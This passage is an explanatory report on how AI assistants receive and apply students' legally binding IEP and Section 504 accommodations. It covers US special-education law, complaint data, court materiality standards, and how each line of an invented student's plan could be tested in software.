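# How reliably AI assistants follow legally binding individual accommodations

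## What an individual legal accommodation requires and how it reaches an AI assistant

An accommodation changes how a school teaches or tests a disabled student without changing what the student must learn. Examples include extra time on a quiz and a recording of a chapter for a student who struggles with print. In the United States, once a public school has written an accommodation into a student's plan, it has a legal duty to that student to provide it.

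AI assistants built on large language models, which generate text in response to text, increasingly write worksheets, explain homework, run practice quizzes and comment on essays. If the student receiving this help has a plan, the school's duty extends to that work. Whether the assistant follows the plan every time is therefore a legal question as well as a practical one. There appears to be no large published test of assistants on real students' plans. Judging their reliability therefore means drawing on research into how language models follow instructions and on the record of schools, and considering how well each applies to a classroom.

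### Two kinds of plan

The individualized education program (IEP) is the fuller of the two American documents. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires one for every public school student who qualifies for special education. About 7.5 million students, nearly 15 percent of all public school students, received services under IDEA in the 2022–23 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns*.

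A team writes the IEP and reviews it at least once a year. The team includes the parents, a special education teacher, usually a general education teacher, a district representative who knows the district's resources, someone who can interpret the evaluation results and, where appropriate, the student. Georgetown Law (2025), in a report on automated IEP generators, describes the IEP as a legally binding document.

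A Section 504 plan is based on a different law, the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. Section 504 of that act bars disability discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including nearly every public school. Students who have a disability but do not need special education often get their accommodations through these plans. The rules for writing them are looser. Federal regulations call for a group of people who know the student and understand the evaluation data, but leave the form of the document largely to the school. Two students can therefore have the same accommodation, such as extra time, under different statutes.

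More people must carry out a plan than wrote it. IDEA's regulations require the school to give each of the student's teachers access to the IEP and to tell each one which specific accommodations to provide. A science teacher who did not attend the IEP meeting has the same obligation as the special education teacher who ran it. *Implementing an Accommodation*, a page from the IRIS Center, a federally funded training centre at Vanderbilt University, notes that most students with disabilities spend most of the day in the general curriculum, so general education teachers are responsible for much of the work. It warns against assuming that only the special education teacher provides accommodations.

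### Maya's plan

Maya is an invented student in grade 7. She has dyslexia, which makes reading and spelling slow and effortful, and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Her IEP lists eight accommodations:

1. Time and a half on quizzes.
2. Directions one step at a time.
3. Text available as audio.
4. A word bank on vocabulary tests.
5. No marks lost for spelling, except on spelling tests.
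6. Never made to read aloud before classmates.
7. A break offered every 20 minutes.
8. A calculator, except where the task tests calculation.

An IEP like Maya's would also include services, goals and modifications, which have different legal effects. A service is something that staff deliver, such as 40 minutes with a reading specialist four times a week. A goal is something Maya should be able to do within a year, such as read a grade 6 passage aloud to her specialist at 110 words a minute. The school must work toward the goal and report her progress, but it is not in breach just because she misses the goal. A modification changes what she is expected to learn, such as ten vocabulary words instead of the twenty her classmates have, or a grade 5 text instead of the grade 7 one.

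Whether a change is an accommodation or a modification depends on what the task is supposed to measure. The IRIS Center gives the example of a text reader, software that speaks printed words aloud. A student may use it on a comprehension test but not on a test of decoding, the skill of turning letters into sounds, because the software would do the decoding for the student. The exceptions in lines 5 and 8 of Maya's plan exist for the same reason. The word bank in line 4 is closer to a modification. It turns a test of recall into a test of recognition, so it counts as an accommodation only if the vocabulary test measures whether she knows what words mean, not whether she can produce them from memory. Her team has to have decided which of these the test measures, and an assistant that sees only the words "word bank" can't tell what they decided.

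This also means that an assistant can go wrong by giving too much help. If it shortens Maya's word list or simplifies the questions because her plan mentions dyslexia, it has made a modification that nobody authorised. The IRIS Center tells teachers to provide only the test accommodations that the plan lists and the particular test allows, and it notes that some accommodations are fine on a classroom quiz but forbidden on a standardized test. It also warns against giving every student with a disability the same accommodation out of convenience, which a software setting could easily do.

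### Why a plan is not a preference

Parents who believe a school has not provided what an IEP requires can complain to the state or ask for a hearing before an impartial officer, and can later go to court. The federal Education Department's Office for Civil Rights takes complaints about Section 504 plans. Most US appeals courts that have considered such claims ask whether the failure was material, so not every lapse breaks the law.

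User preferences in software record how a person likes things done, such as dark mode, metric units or short answers. Maya's eight lines fit poorly among them for several reasons, though designers would naturally put them there.

A team, not Maya, chose the plan's wording. They wrote it for teachers, and the assistant has to work out what "one step at a time" means in a chat window without being able to ask them. Maya also cannot cancel a line by telling the assistant to ignore it. Until she reaches the age of majority, her parents hold the rights under IDEA, and changing the plan takes a team meeting or a written amendment that the parents and the district agree to. Some lines do leave her a choice. Line 7 obliges the school to offer a break, so she can turn one down without anyone breaching the plan. Line 6 forbids compelling her to read aloud but leaves her free to volunteer. But the text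 of line 2 makes no exception if she types that she wants all the steps at once.

She may never notice a breach, and this is the feature that matters most for reliability. If a grading assistant takes two marks off her history paragraph for misspelling "parliament", she sees a lower score and probably no reason for it. If quiz software gives her 20 minutes when the plan entitles her to 30, nothing on the screen shows that she is missing ten minutes. Companies usually learn about unmet preferences from complaints and ratings. These will be a weak signal from a twelve-year-old who does not know the plan by heart, and weaker still when the breach makes the task feel easier, as an unauthorised modification might.

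The assistant itself owes Maya nothing in law. The school does, and it keeps the duty when it hands the task to software.

Similar duties to individuals exist outside American schools. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US employer with 15 or more employees must make reasonable accommodations for a qualified worker with a disability unless this would cause undue hardship. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires employers, service providers and schools to make reasonable adjustments. In England, a child or young person up to age 25 whose needs go beyond what schools ordinarily provide can have an education, health and care plan, and the local authority must secure the special educational provision set out in it. The differences between these duties would matter to a designer. For instance, an American worker can refuse a workplace accommodation, but a seventh grader cannot refuse an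 accommodation in an IEP.

### How a plan becomes text in front of a model

A language model's only information about Maya comes from its context, which is all the text it receives when it writes an answer, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The model stores nothing between answers, so the application around it saves the conversation and sends the relevant text again each time Maya types a message. If a product seems to remember her, other software has saved a note and put it back into the context.

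Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English, 100 tokens make about 75 words. Each model limits how many tokens it can accept at once, but many current models accept hundreds of thousands, so space is rarely a problem. A 20-page IEP with 400 words per page is just under 11,000 tokens, and Maya's eight lines are roughly 100, or about 1 percent of the document. It is harder to ensure that those eight lines affect the answer when the context also contains the rest of the IEP, a lesson, a rubric and an hour of conversation.

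Part of the context usually comes from the operator, the company or school that runs the assistant, as a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. A school's system prompt for a tutor might instruct the model to be encouraging, stay on the subject and never write an essay for a student. Developers train models to give these instructions more weight than what a user types later. This training produces a strong tendency but no guarantee, and the tendency depends on where an instruction appears and how it is worded. Models have no basic built-in mechanism that marks "Offer a break every 20 minutes" as a federal obligation and "use a friendly voice" as a matter of tone.

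### Three routes, and a gap

The simplest way for a plan to reach an assistant is for a teacher to paste it in. Edutopia describes a special education teacher, Celeste, who gives ChatGPT a student's reading level, recent assessment data and notes on interests and frustrations, leaves out the name and other identifying details, and asks for draft goals for the student's plan. A teacher could also paste in a list of accommodations and ask for a worksheet. Pasting needs no new software, but the teacher has to remember to do it, and in an ordinary chat the pasted text applies only to that conversation.

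Entering a student's accommodations into a chatbot also raises a privacy problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, warns that a chatbot company can collect and probably store any student information in a query, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads CDT's work on disability rights in technology policy, told GovTech that the federal student privacy law, FERPA, lets schools disclose some information to contractors. So it matters a good deal whether the school has an agreement with the vendor, and a teacher who logs in to a consumer chatbot generally isn't covered by one.

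Agreements of that sort make the second route possible, in which a school platform inserts the plan. The platform stores each student's accommodations and adds them to the system prompt whenever that student, or a teacher preparing work for that student, opens a session. Districts already have much of what this requires. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Mt. Diablo Unified, a California district, has agreements with Google and with MagicSchool AI, a company that sells AI tools for schools, in which the companies promise to protect sensitive student data. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio’s AI in Education Strategy*, state guidance last revised in December 2025, describes specialized platforms that generate goals, accommodations and instructional materials for individual students. Nobody has to remember to enter the accommodations each time, but the platform's copy can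 become outdated when the team amends the plan.

On the third route, the assistant looks the plan up. The developer gives the model a tool, which lets it query another program, here the school's student records system. The model sends a query, and the text the system returns is added to the context. This copy is as current as the records. But the model has to make the query, get the right student and receive the right passage, and part of the plan can be lost at any of these steps.

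Often none of these things happens. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a CDT report that drew on a survey of students, found that 73 percent of students with an IEP or Section 504 plan had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63 percent of other students. Half of those with a plan did so at least once a week, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Some of this use is private, and a school's duty may not cover it. Still, 31 percent of students who talked with AI for personal reasons did so on a device or software that their school supplied, and 24 percent of teachers said that AI had appeared in an education tool they were already using. Maya could start using an assistant added this way before anyone has considered how it would receive her plan.

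### What teachers wanted an assistant to know

The most direct evidence on what teachers would want here comes from *Co-designing Large Language Model Tools for Project-Based Learning with K-12 Educators* (Ravi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a design exercise in which 41 American teachers worked on AI tools for courses built around long projects. Eleven teachers with experience of such courses gave interviews, sketched tools in two workshops and commented on mock-up screens. The other 30, all teachers of science, technology and related subjects, reviewed the same screens in a two-hour session.

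When asked what data the tool should have, the workshop teachers wanted full student profiles with standardized test scores, reading and mathematics levels, and the accommodations in students' IEPs. Their example was adjusting deadlines for students who need extra time. One teacher's storyboard for a project-planning chatbot included a step where the chatbot and teacher discuss the needs of students with physical, academic or behavioural difficulties. In the researchers' subsequent mock-ups, the screen for rubrics (the scoring guides that teachers grade from) let a teacher enter IEP and Section 504 requirements and choose competencies for particular students. The tool would then produce a separate version of the rubric for each of those students.

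That screen shows how easily the legal categories can be confused. Entering "no marks lost for spelling" adjusts how the teacher scores Maya. Choosing different competencies for her may change what she has to learn, which would be a modification. The standards were meant to stay consistent across students, but the form takes both inputs side by side, so the teacher has to keep them apart. The deadline example raises a similar problem. Maya's plan gives her time and a half on quizzes but doesn't mention project deadlines, so a tool that treated "extra time" as a later due date would grant something she has no right to and might still fail to give her the extra quiz time she is entitled to.

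The same teachers worried about putting disability information into such a system at all, and suggested anonymized profiles and secure links to the school's existing learning software. Ravi and colleagues recommended processing the data on the teacher's device or within a secure school network, and replacing names with pseudonyms. Pseudonyms work well for a worksheet but are harder to use with a live tutor, because some part of the system has to link the person typing to that student's accommodations. The platform can hold that link and pass the model only the accommodations, without a name or a diagnosis.

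The study is evidence only of what these teachers wanted from an AI tool. They reviewed drawings of one, so the study cannot show whether a working tool would have followed the accommodations it received. The teachers were also volunteers, probably keener on AI than most, and the participant tables list none whose subject was special education.

### Drafting plans and carrying them out

Figures on AI in special education mostly describe the writing of plans. In CDT's survey, 57 percent of licensed special education teachers said they had used AI to help with IEPs or Section 504 plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39 percent a year earlier. The tasks broke down as follows:

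| Use of AI, 2024–25 | Share of special education teachers |
|---|---|
| Any help with an IEP or Section 504 plan | 57% |
| Finding trends in a student's progress, to set goals | 31% |
| Summarizing a plan | 30% |
| Choosing specific accommodations | 28% |
| Writing only the narrative part | 21% |
| Writing a plan in full | 15% |

The sample was 275 teachers, so the main figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. Sampling error alone cannot explain the 18-point rise, but changes to the questionnaire may explain part of it. Laird and colleagues note that the earlier survey asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" and only about IEPs, while the later one asked about AI in general and showed some respondents a version that added Section 504 plans. K-12 Dive reports that the wider teacher sample covered grades 6 to 12, which fits Maya's case but provides little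 evidence about elementary schools.

Later reporting gives fewer figures. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) found that the practice was spreading while many districts had no policy on it. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reported on a district that had cut its preparation time by half. However, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported from an EdWeek Research Center survey that AI use among educators in general held steady over the year to November 2026, so the 57 percent may not have kept rising at the earlier rate.

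None of this measures how often an assistant carries out a plan. Summarizing comes closest to doing so, since the science teacher may work from a one-page summary, but the survey did not cover what the summaries were for. Official guidance also focuses on work for adults. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce separates uses of AI while a team develops an IEP from uses once the IEP exists, and nearly everything on the second list is for adults to do, such as charting progress data, finding suitable interventions, translating jargon for families, and transcribing meetings. Apart from a brief mention of assistive technology, the list does not cover uses like giving Maya her directions one step at a time.

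Figures for ordinary teaching better indicate how often AI is involved in carrying out accommodations. In the same CDT survey, 69 percent of all teachers said they used AI to develop curriculum and content, and 45 percent used AI grading tools. Most of these teachers would not describe themselves as using AI in special education. But line 4 applies whenever one of them uses AI to generate a vocabulary test for Maya's class, and line 5 applies whenever one uses it to grade her essay.

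Local rules will determine how much students use AI assistants directly. New York City has a moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade in the 2026–27 school year (ABC News, *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust*, 2026). At school, a seventh grader there would encounter AI assistants mainly through the worksheets, quizzes and grades her teachers produce with them.

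## How often schools fail to deliver accommodations, and why

There appears to be no national figure for the share of accommodations that American schools deliver, so we can't tell whether an assistant that misses one accommodation in twenty does better or worse than the teachers around it. To produce that figure, observers would have to sit in classrooms and count how often accommodations were due and how often students got them. The published statistics cover only complaints, findings on those complaints, and faults in how states supervise their districts.

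### What the official numbers count

The count of written state complaints is the figure that most directly reflects what happens in classrooms. Anyone can file a complaint for free alleging that a school broke IDEA, and the state then has 60 days to investigate and decide. States received 9,927 complaints in 2023–24, according to a K-12 Dive report on an analysis by the Center for Appropriate Dispute Resolution in Special Education (CADRE), a federal technical assistance centre. That was 22 percent more than a year earlier and 79 percent above the average of the previous ten years. The Council for Exceptional Children's *States Report an Increase in Special Education-Related Complaints* (2026) gives newer figures, but from a survey of only 31 states. Complaints in those states rose 46 percent, from 7,907 in 2024–25 to 11,523 in 2025–26.

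CADRE's *National & State DR Data Dashboard* converts such counts into rates per 10,000 children in special education. The 2023–24 total works out to roughly 13 per 10,000, based on about 7.5 million children. This rate is a poor guide to how often schools deliver accommodations. Families can complain only about lapses they notice, and a complaint can instead be about an evaluation, a suspension or late paperwork. One complaint can also cover many children. In March 2026, for example, the District of Columbia's education agency, OSSE, found that the city's public schools had failed to provide the speech-language services in the IEPs of 60 students. Filings also depend on where families live and whom they trust. California, Massachusetts and Texas produced 39 percent of the 2023–24 total, and the Council for Exceptional Children links the latest jump partly to lost faith in the federal Education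 Department.

States that investigate complaints often find noncompliance. According to K-12 Dive, 55.6 percent of state complaint reports had findings of noncompliance in 2021–22, compared with a ten-year average of 62.8 percent. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Special Education State Complaint End of Year Report* for 2024–25 lists 231 reports, 174 of them with findings. That is 75 percent of the reports but 54 percent of the 321 complaints filed. Neither percentage applies to students whose families never complained.

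Few states publish the share of IDEA allegations that concern accommodations, but Arizona does. *Dispute Resolution Summary FY25* (Studer, 2026) reports that accommodations made up 12 percent (about 29) of the 242 IDEA allegations the state investigated in fiscal year 2025, and 11 percent (about 35) of the 321 it investigated in the following year up to April 21. In both years, accommodations and service delivery were the two most common subjects of noncompliance findings. The South Dakota Department of Education's *FFY24 (SY 2024-2025) State Complaint Summary* lists a complaint solely about accommodations that the state upheld.

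Federal monitoring is further removed from individual students, since the Education Department's special education office mainly examines how states supervise their districts. In its June 2025 ratings, 19 states met IDEA's requirements and 30 needed assistance, according to OPEN MINDS's *2025 Determination Letters On State Implementation Of IDEA* (2025). When the U.S. Department of Education (2025) monitored Iowa, it made seven findings of noncompliance but noted that it had not examined how all of the state's districts carried out the law. The office's capacity has been in doubt. The Education Law Center's *IDEA Policy Review* (2026) describes layoff notices to many of the office's staff during the 2025 government shutdown, before Congress intervened in November.

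Civil rights complaints are even harder to interpret. The Office for Civil Rights received more than 9,000 complaints between March and September 2025 and resolved 7,072, about 90 percent of them by dismissal, according to a Government Accountability Office report cited by K-12 Dive. The complaints cover race and sex discrimination as well as disability, and a dismissal does not show that a school delivered accommodations. Investigation and enforcement are moving to the Justice Department under an agreement announced in June 2026, so later counts may be hard to compare with earlier ones.

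### A substitute, a fidget and a spelling test

Individual cases show more about how schools fail to deliver accommodations. In the Colorado Department of Education's *State Complaint SC2025-605*, decided in November 2025, a state investigator reconstructed several alleged lapses day by day. The student was a ten-year-old boy in School District 49 with a specific learning disability. His IEP listed 14 accommodations, and a later version listed 18.

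The school had a careful system for sharing accommodations with staff. Teachers could open the full IEP online, and case managers gave them an "IEP snapshot", a short extract with the student's goals and accommodations. In 2024–25 staff delivered the snapshots by hand and discussed them with each teacher before students arrived. Printed copies stayed in a folder and a cabinet in every classroom. School rules required teachers to highlight the accommodations in their written plans for substitutes, and a teaching assistant who knew the snapshots usually helped when a substitute took the class.

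The boy's parents alleged that the school had not made the IEP accessible to staff and that it had missed accommodations on particular days. The investigator compared each claim with the text of the plan:

| What the parents said he was owed | What the IEP said | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A spelling test of 5 to 7 words, November 2024 | "Shortened assignments as appropriate" | Not required |
| Fidgets (small objects to handle while working), December 2024 | "Access to wiggle seat and/or fidgets" | Not delivered on one day |
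| A partner to read assignments to him, December 2024 | A seat next to "a positive peer model" | Not required |
| Fidgets and chances to stand, August 2025 | Fidgets, and standing at the back of the room | Delivered |
| An adult to read tests to him, August 2025 | A human reader or text-to-speech "when not assessing reading" | Delivered |

The single miss happened on December 18, 2024, when the boy's teacher was unexpectedly absent and the school's several backups all failed. The teacher had left no substitute plan, and the substitute did not know about the cabinet. No teaching assistant was there to help, because the substitute had been filling that job herself. The boy went home upset and told his parents that the substitute had made him put his fidget away. She could not remember, and the department accepted his account.

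The department found that the school had breached procedure by not telling the substitute about her duties under the IEP, and that the boy went without one accommodation on one day. It judged that neither failure had denied him an appropriate education, and it ordered no remedy. It contrasted the case with a 2017 Nevada decision, in which the state ordered a district that had no procedures for informing substitutes to write them. District 49 already had good procedures, which had failed once.

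An assistant that starts a session without the plan in its context is in much the same position as that substitute, but it could go on working without the plan every day until somebody noticed.

### Why accommodations go missing

The wording of the Colorado plan caused more of the dispute than the substitute did. The boy's teacher had told his parents she gave him shorter spelling tests, and they assumed the IEP required it. The school wanted to remain free to choose between a long list of easy words and a short list of hard ones. The department held both sides to the text, and because the text included the words "as appropriate", the boy had nothing he could enforce on that test. His parents also thought "positive peer model" meant a classmate who would read to him, while the staff meant a classmate who behaved well. A software designer would also have to guess what the two phrases meant,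 and nobody could tell afterwards whether the guess was wrong.

Teachers also have many accommodations to remember. At the national rate of nearly 15 percent, a middle school science teacher with 120 students would have about 18 with IEPs. If each plan listed 14 accommodations, as the Colorado boy's first one did, the teacher would have about 250 to apply, before counting any Section 504 plans. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why schools summarize plans in snapshots, which can leave accommodations out.

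Staffing and training limit what schools can do. In 2024–25, 45 states reported shortages of special educators, according to Learning Policy Institute figures cited by K-12 Dive. Shortages mostly threaten services that need a specialist, such as speech therapy. Any teacher can give extra time if they know it is due and understand when it applies. From 2025–26, the Colorado school required general education teachers to attend three special education trainings and sign a statement that they had read and understood their snapshots. The decision contains no evidence on whether signing the statement improves delivery.

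Some plans include more than a school can provide. Kors argues that lenient courts encourage this in *In Need of Better Material*, a 2022 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. A district can placate parents in a tense meeting by adding provisions it is not confident it can meet, because a court may later excuse the shortfall.

Finally, schools often keep no record of delivery. According to a 2010 federal letter quoted by Studer, IDEA's main part has no specific rule requiring schools to document that a child received what was promised in the IEP. General grant rules do require records sufficient to show compliance, but don't specify their form. In the Colorado case, neither the parents nor the district had kept the disputed spelling test. The district expected case managers to track the use of accommodations, but the findings about particular days were based largely on people's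 memories. Software can log the length of every quiz it times, which few teachers could do by hand.

### How large a shortfall breaks the law

IDEA entitles each eligible child to a free appropriate public education, which it defines as including services provided "in conformity with" the IEP. Courts have had to decide how closely the services must match the IEP.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Van Duyn v. Baker School District 5J* (2007). Christopher Van Duyn, a 13-year-old with severe autism, moved to a middle school in Oregon in 2001 with an IEP that called for 8 to 10 hours of mathematics a week. An administrative law judge found that he was missing an average of five hours a week and ordered the district to provide the missing hours. The appeals court agreed that the original shortfall was material but held that the district had since corrected it.

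The court excused the other shortfalls. An autism specialist who should have visited twice a week came a dozen times in three months, about half the promised number, but other autism consultants also visited. Christopher's aide never had the state training that the IEP specified, though she attended local classes. Staff applied parts of his behaviour plan loosely, but the judges noted that the IEP gave no exact instructions for using those techniques and that his behaviour seemed to have improved.

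The Ninth Circuit's first opinion, in April 2007, defined a material failure as one where services "fall significantly short" of those the IEP requires. The amended opinion in September replaced this with "more than a minor discrepancy". The new wording appears easier for students to meet, since a shortfall can be more than minor without being significant. The amended opinion also made clear that a student need not prove educational harm, although progress or decline can count as evidence. But the family must prove that the failure happened, which is hard when nobody has recorded which services were delivered.

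Twelve years later, the Eleventh Circuit's *L.J. v. School Board of Broward County* (2019) explained how to apply such a test. L.J., a boy with autism, attended a Florida middle school that had to follow his elementary school IEP because IDEA generally keeps the old plan in force while parents and school dispute a new one. The court told judges to consider how much the school had withheld and how important it was in view of the whole IEP, and to add up small failures, which together may amount to a material one. It ruled for the school, in large part because L.J. had missed well over 100 days of seventh grade for reasons the court did not blame on the school.

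One dispute in that case was over late lesson plans. The IEP entitled L.J.'s mother to receive them at least seven days ahead, but they arrived an average of 4.42 days ahead. Judge Jordan, dissenting in part, looked at a six-week stretch in which 25 of 30 plans came late. He considered the failure material because the notice gave L.J.'s mother time to prepare him for each class, and he preferred the Ninth Circuit's wording because it slightly favors the child. The majority was not persuaded. An average can hide six weeks of mostly late plans, and it could also hide a period when an assistant makes many errors.

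These cases offer something close to measured delivery, though only for students whose families went to law. Kors describes several others, and together they show roughly where judges have drawn the line:

| Case | What the IEP promised | What the student got | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Duyn* (9th Cir. 2007) | 8–10 hours of mathematics a week | About 5 hours a week too few | Yes |
| *Sumter County v. Heffernan* (4th Cir. 2011) | 15 hours of behavioural therapy a week | 7.5–10 hours, provided incorrectly | Yes |
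| *Holman v. District of Columbia* (D.D.C. 2016) | A set amount of services | 17 percent of them | Yes |
| *Houston v. Bobby R.* (5th Cir. 2000) | An hour of speech therapy a week | None from January to May, then 25 hours in summer | No |
| *L.J.* (11th Cir. 2019) | Lesson plans 7 days ahead | 4.42 days ahead on average | No |

*Bobby R.* is the closest of these cases to Maya's situation. The student, Caius, had dyslexia and attention deficit disorder. His sixth-grade IEP entitled him to highlighted and taped texts, but the school provided them inconsistently. The Fifth Circuit asked whether the school had failed to implement "substantial or significant" provisions of the IEP, and decided that it had not.

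### Whether the law should forgive small failures

The Eleventh Circuit gave several reasons for tolerating some deviations from an IEP. "Conformity" means general agreement, not necessarily exact correspondence. Children can outgrow a plan before its annual review, and some provisions stop making sense. For example, L.J.'s IEP required weekly meetings with his general education teacher, but in middle school he had six such teachers, so the school rotated them through the meetings. The court also reasoned that if every deviation broke the law, a school doing its best with an outdated plan would be in the same legal position as one that had given up.

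Judge Ferguson, dissenting in *Van Duyn*, thought judges should not decide which parts of an agreed plan matter, because Christopher's team had 12 members who knew him and had included each item for a reason. Ferguson also doubted that anyone could apply the materiality test. If an IEP requires ten hours of tutoring a week, he asked, is nine a minor discrepancy? Is eight, or seven? The majority replied that judges have decided what is material for centuries, for example in contract law. That is true, but it gives teachers little help with everyday decisions.

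In *Failure to Implement the IEP*, Perry Zirkel, a scholar of special education law, sorts the positions of courts and critics into three approaches. The most demanding for families requires both a substantial failure and too little educational benefit. The second, which *Van Duyn* fits best, requires only a substantial failure. The third, which Zirkel favours, treats any failure as a violation of federal law unless it is clearly negligible, such as ending a quiz ten seconds early.

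Kors accepts Ferguson's complaint about vagueness and adds another. If an IEP offers only the minimum education the law requires, even a small shortfall in delivery would leave the student below that minimum. Yet the student could not successfully challenge the plan, because its text is adequate, or its delivery, because the shortfall is small. Kors also rejects a strict rule because it would discourage schools from writing ambitious plans. Kors instead proposes treating each failure as a violation unless the school can justify it. The school would have to show that unforeseen or unavoidable circumstances caused the failure and that it responded proportionately, by promptly amending the IEP and making up the loss in the meantime.

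Kors's proposal is not the law, but it is useful for judging software failures. The case for tolerance rests on events such as a therapist resigning, a child refusing to attend or a teacher falling ill. An outage during a test is similar. A timer that fails to apply a stored instruction is harder to excuse, because the school could have checked it before the first quiz. Courts may still apply the same tolerant standard to both, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on an AI assistant's failure to follow an IEP.

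### Claims of discrimination

A student with only a Section 504 plan cannot rely on IDEA's guarantee. The family can complain to the Office for Civil Rights, use the district's own hearing procedure, or sue for discrimination. The usual standard also differs from IDEA's, because Section 504's regulations require a school to meet disabled students' needs as adequately as it meets those of others. What the student received is therefore compared with what other students received as well as with the written plan. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) imposes similar duties on public bodies, even those that take no federal money. A missed accommodation can be evidence of discrimination under either law, but a single lapse does not automatically prove it.

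Students with IEPs can also sue under the ADA and Section 504, often to seek damages. Under IDEA, a court can order extra teaching, reimbursement of private tuition or payment of legal fees, but it cannot award damages for past harm. Under the other two laws it can, if the student proves intentional discrimination. Most appeals courts accept deliberate indifference as proof, meaning that officials knew a violation was substantially likely and failed to act. Until 2025, several of these courts held students suing over their education to a higher standard, requiring them to prove bad faith or gross misjudgment.

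The US Supreme Court ended that special requirement in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* in June 2025. A.J.T., a teenager with severe epilepsy, had so many seizures in the morning that she could not attend school before noon. Her previous district had taught her in the evenings. Osseo, in Minnesota, refused to do so, and she received 4.25 hours of teaching a day while other students received about 6.5. She won under IDEA, but the Eighth Circuit rejected her discrimination claims because she had not shown that the district acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgment. The Supreme Court held unanimously that students face the same standards as anyone else who sues under the two disability laws, and sent the case back. It did not decide what level of intent a claim for damages requires.

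*A.J.T.* was about a service the district would not provide, rather than one it had promised and forgotten. Its effect on cases about forgotten accommodations depends on what the school knew. A hidden fault in a quiz timer would be weak evidence of deliberate indifference. If Maya's parents had reported the fault twice and nobody had fixed it, their case would be much stronger, regardless of who is ultimately responsible for the software. Delivery logs could therefore help either side, by proving that the school provided the extra time or that staff had access to evidence of a failure for months.

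### Which of Maya's lines would be material

None of these courts ruled on a plan like Maya's, so applying the test to it takes some guesswork. Her sessions with a reading specialist would probably weigh more than any single accommodation. On the other hand, the accommodations apply many times a day, and a software fault could block one of them completely. The following are plausible readings of the cases, not settled law:

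| Line of Maya's plan | Probably minor | Plausibly material |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time and a half on quizzes | One quiz at the ordinary length | Ordinary time on most quizzes in a term |
| 2. Directions one step at a time | A few answers with all the steps at once | All the steps at once in nearly every lesson |
| 3. Text as audio | One chapter without a recording | No audio for a whole course |
| 4. Word bank on vocabulary tests | One test without it | Most tests without it, with falling scores |
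| 5. No marks lost for spelling | Two marks off one paragraph | Deductions that lower a course grade |
| 6. Never made to read aloud | One incident, quickly put right | Repeated compulsion, or one incident with lasting effects |
| 7. A break offered every 20 minutes | An offer a few minutes late | No offers for weeks |
| 8. A calculator | One worksheet without it | No calculator all term where the plan allows one |

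Families do dispute provisions like line 2. In January 2025 a parent complained to the Oregon Department of Education that a district had not used a checklist to break down multistep assignments, as the student's IEP required. A violation of line 2 would also be hard to prove, since someone would have to reread the conversations and judge what counted as a step.

Line 6 fits the table least well. The other lines entitle Maya to something, so a court can compare the amount delivered with the amount owed. Line 6 is a prohibition, and one breach in front of 25 classmates could matter more than ten late breaks. In a 2020 Fifth Circuit case that Kors recounts, a school repeatedly put a boy in time-out, which was not on his IEP's list of approved responses. The court found a material failure, but it relied on the repetition and on his falling grades and worsening behaviour. A claim based on a single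 incident would probably have to rest on how important the line is to the student. The Colorado department treated one accommodation missed on one day as minor.

Small misses across several lines would count together under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, but an overall success rate could still mislead a court or a school. Suppose Maya's lines apply 20 times a day over a 180-day school year, or 3,600 times, and 60 of those are quizzes. An assistant that never gave her extra time on a quiz but followed all the other lines perfectly would score just over 98 percent.

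## Turning a written plan into instructions that can be tested

An IEP team writes for adults who know the student and can ask the case manager what a line means. A language model has only the plan's text, so it will follow one interpretation of an ambiguous line and perhaps a different one the next day. Its output won't show that other interpretations were possible.

In a chat window, line 2 has at least three plausible readings. The assistant could write a numbered list with one action per line, send a single action and wait for Maya to report that she has finished, or send one action and show the next after a short pause. A developer could defend any of these from the plan's six words, though the numbered list may be what her team wanted to avoid. Nobody can measure how reliably an assistant follows line 2 until someone decides which reading counts as following it.

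### What each line demands

Maya's eight lines look alike on paper but make very different demands on software:

| Line | Type | When it applies | Written exception | How to check it | Can a text assistant do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time and a half on quizzes | Requirement | On a timed quiz | None | Measure | No, the quiz timer controls it |
| 2. Directions one step at a time | Requirement | When giving directions | None | Judge what counts as a step | Yes |
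| 3. Text as audio | Requirement | Always | None | Measure | No, it needs speech software |
| 4. Word bank on vocabulary tests | Requirement | On a vocabulary test | None | Measure that it is there, judge whether it helps | Yes |
| 5. No marks lost for spelling | Prohibition | When grading | Spelling tests | Measure, if the grader gives a reason for each deduction | Yes |
| 6. Never made to read aloud | Prohibition | Always | None | Judge | Partly |
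| 7. A break offered every 20 minutes | Requirement | After each 20 minutes of work | None | Measure | No, it needs a clock |
| 8. A calculator | Requirement | In work with numbers | Tasks that test calculation | Judge what the task tests | Partly |

A program that writes text can fully carry out only lines 2, 4 and 5. If a school puts line 1 in the system prompt and does nothing else, the model may tell Maya that she has 30 minutes while the quiz software still closes after 20. Line 7 fails in a similar way because a model has the time only if the application puts it in the context. In an ordinary chat, the model also writes only when someone sends a message, so it can't interrupt a student who has been reading silently for half an hour. Lines like these need ordinary software around the model.

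Line 6 matters when a teacher asks for a lesson plan, because the assistant might put Maya on the rota of students who read to the class. It hardly matters in a private chat, where the assistant cannot make anyone do that.

The exceptions in lines 5 and 8 depend on what a task measures, so someone has to label each task with what it measures before software can apply either line correctly. Line 3 probably needs an exception too, for tests of decoding. Her team did not write one, so an assistant that follows the line literally would read such a test aloud.

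### When the law leaves the scope open

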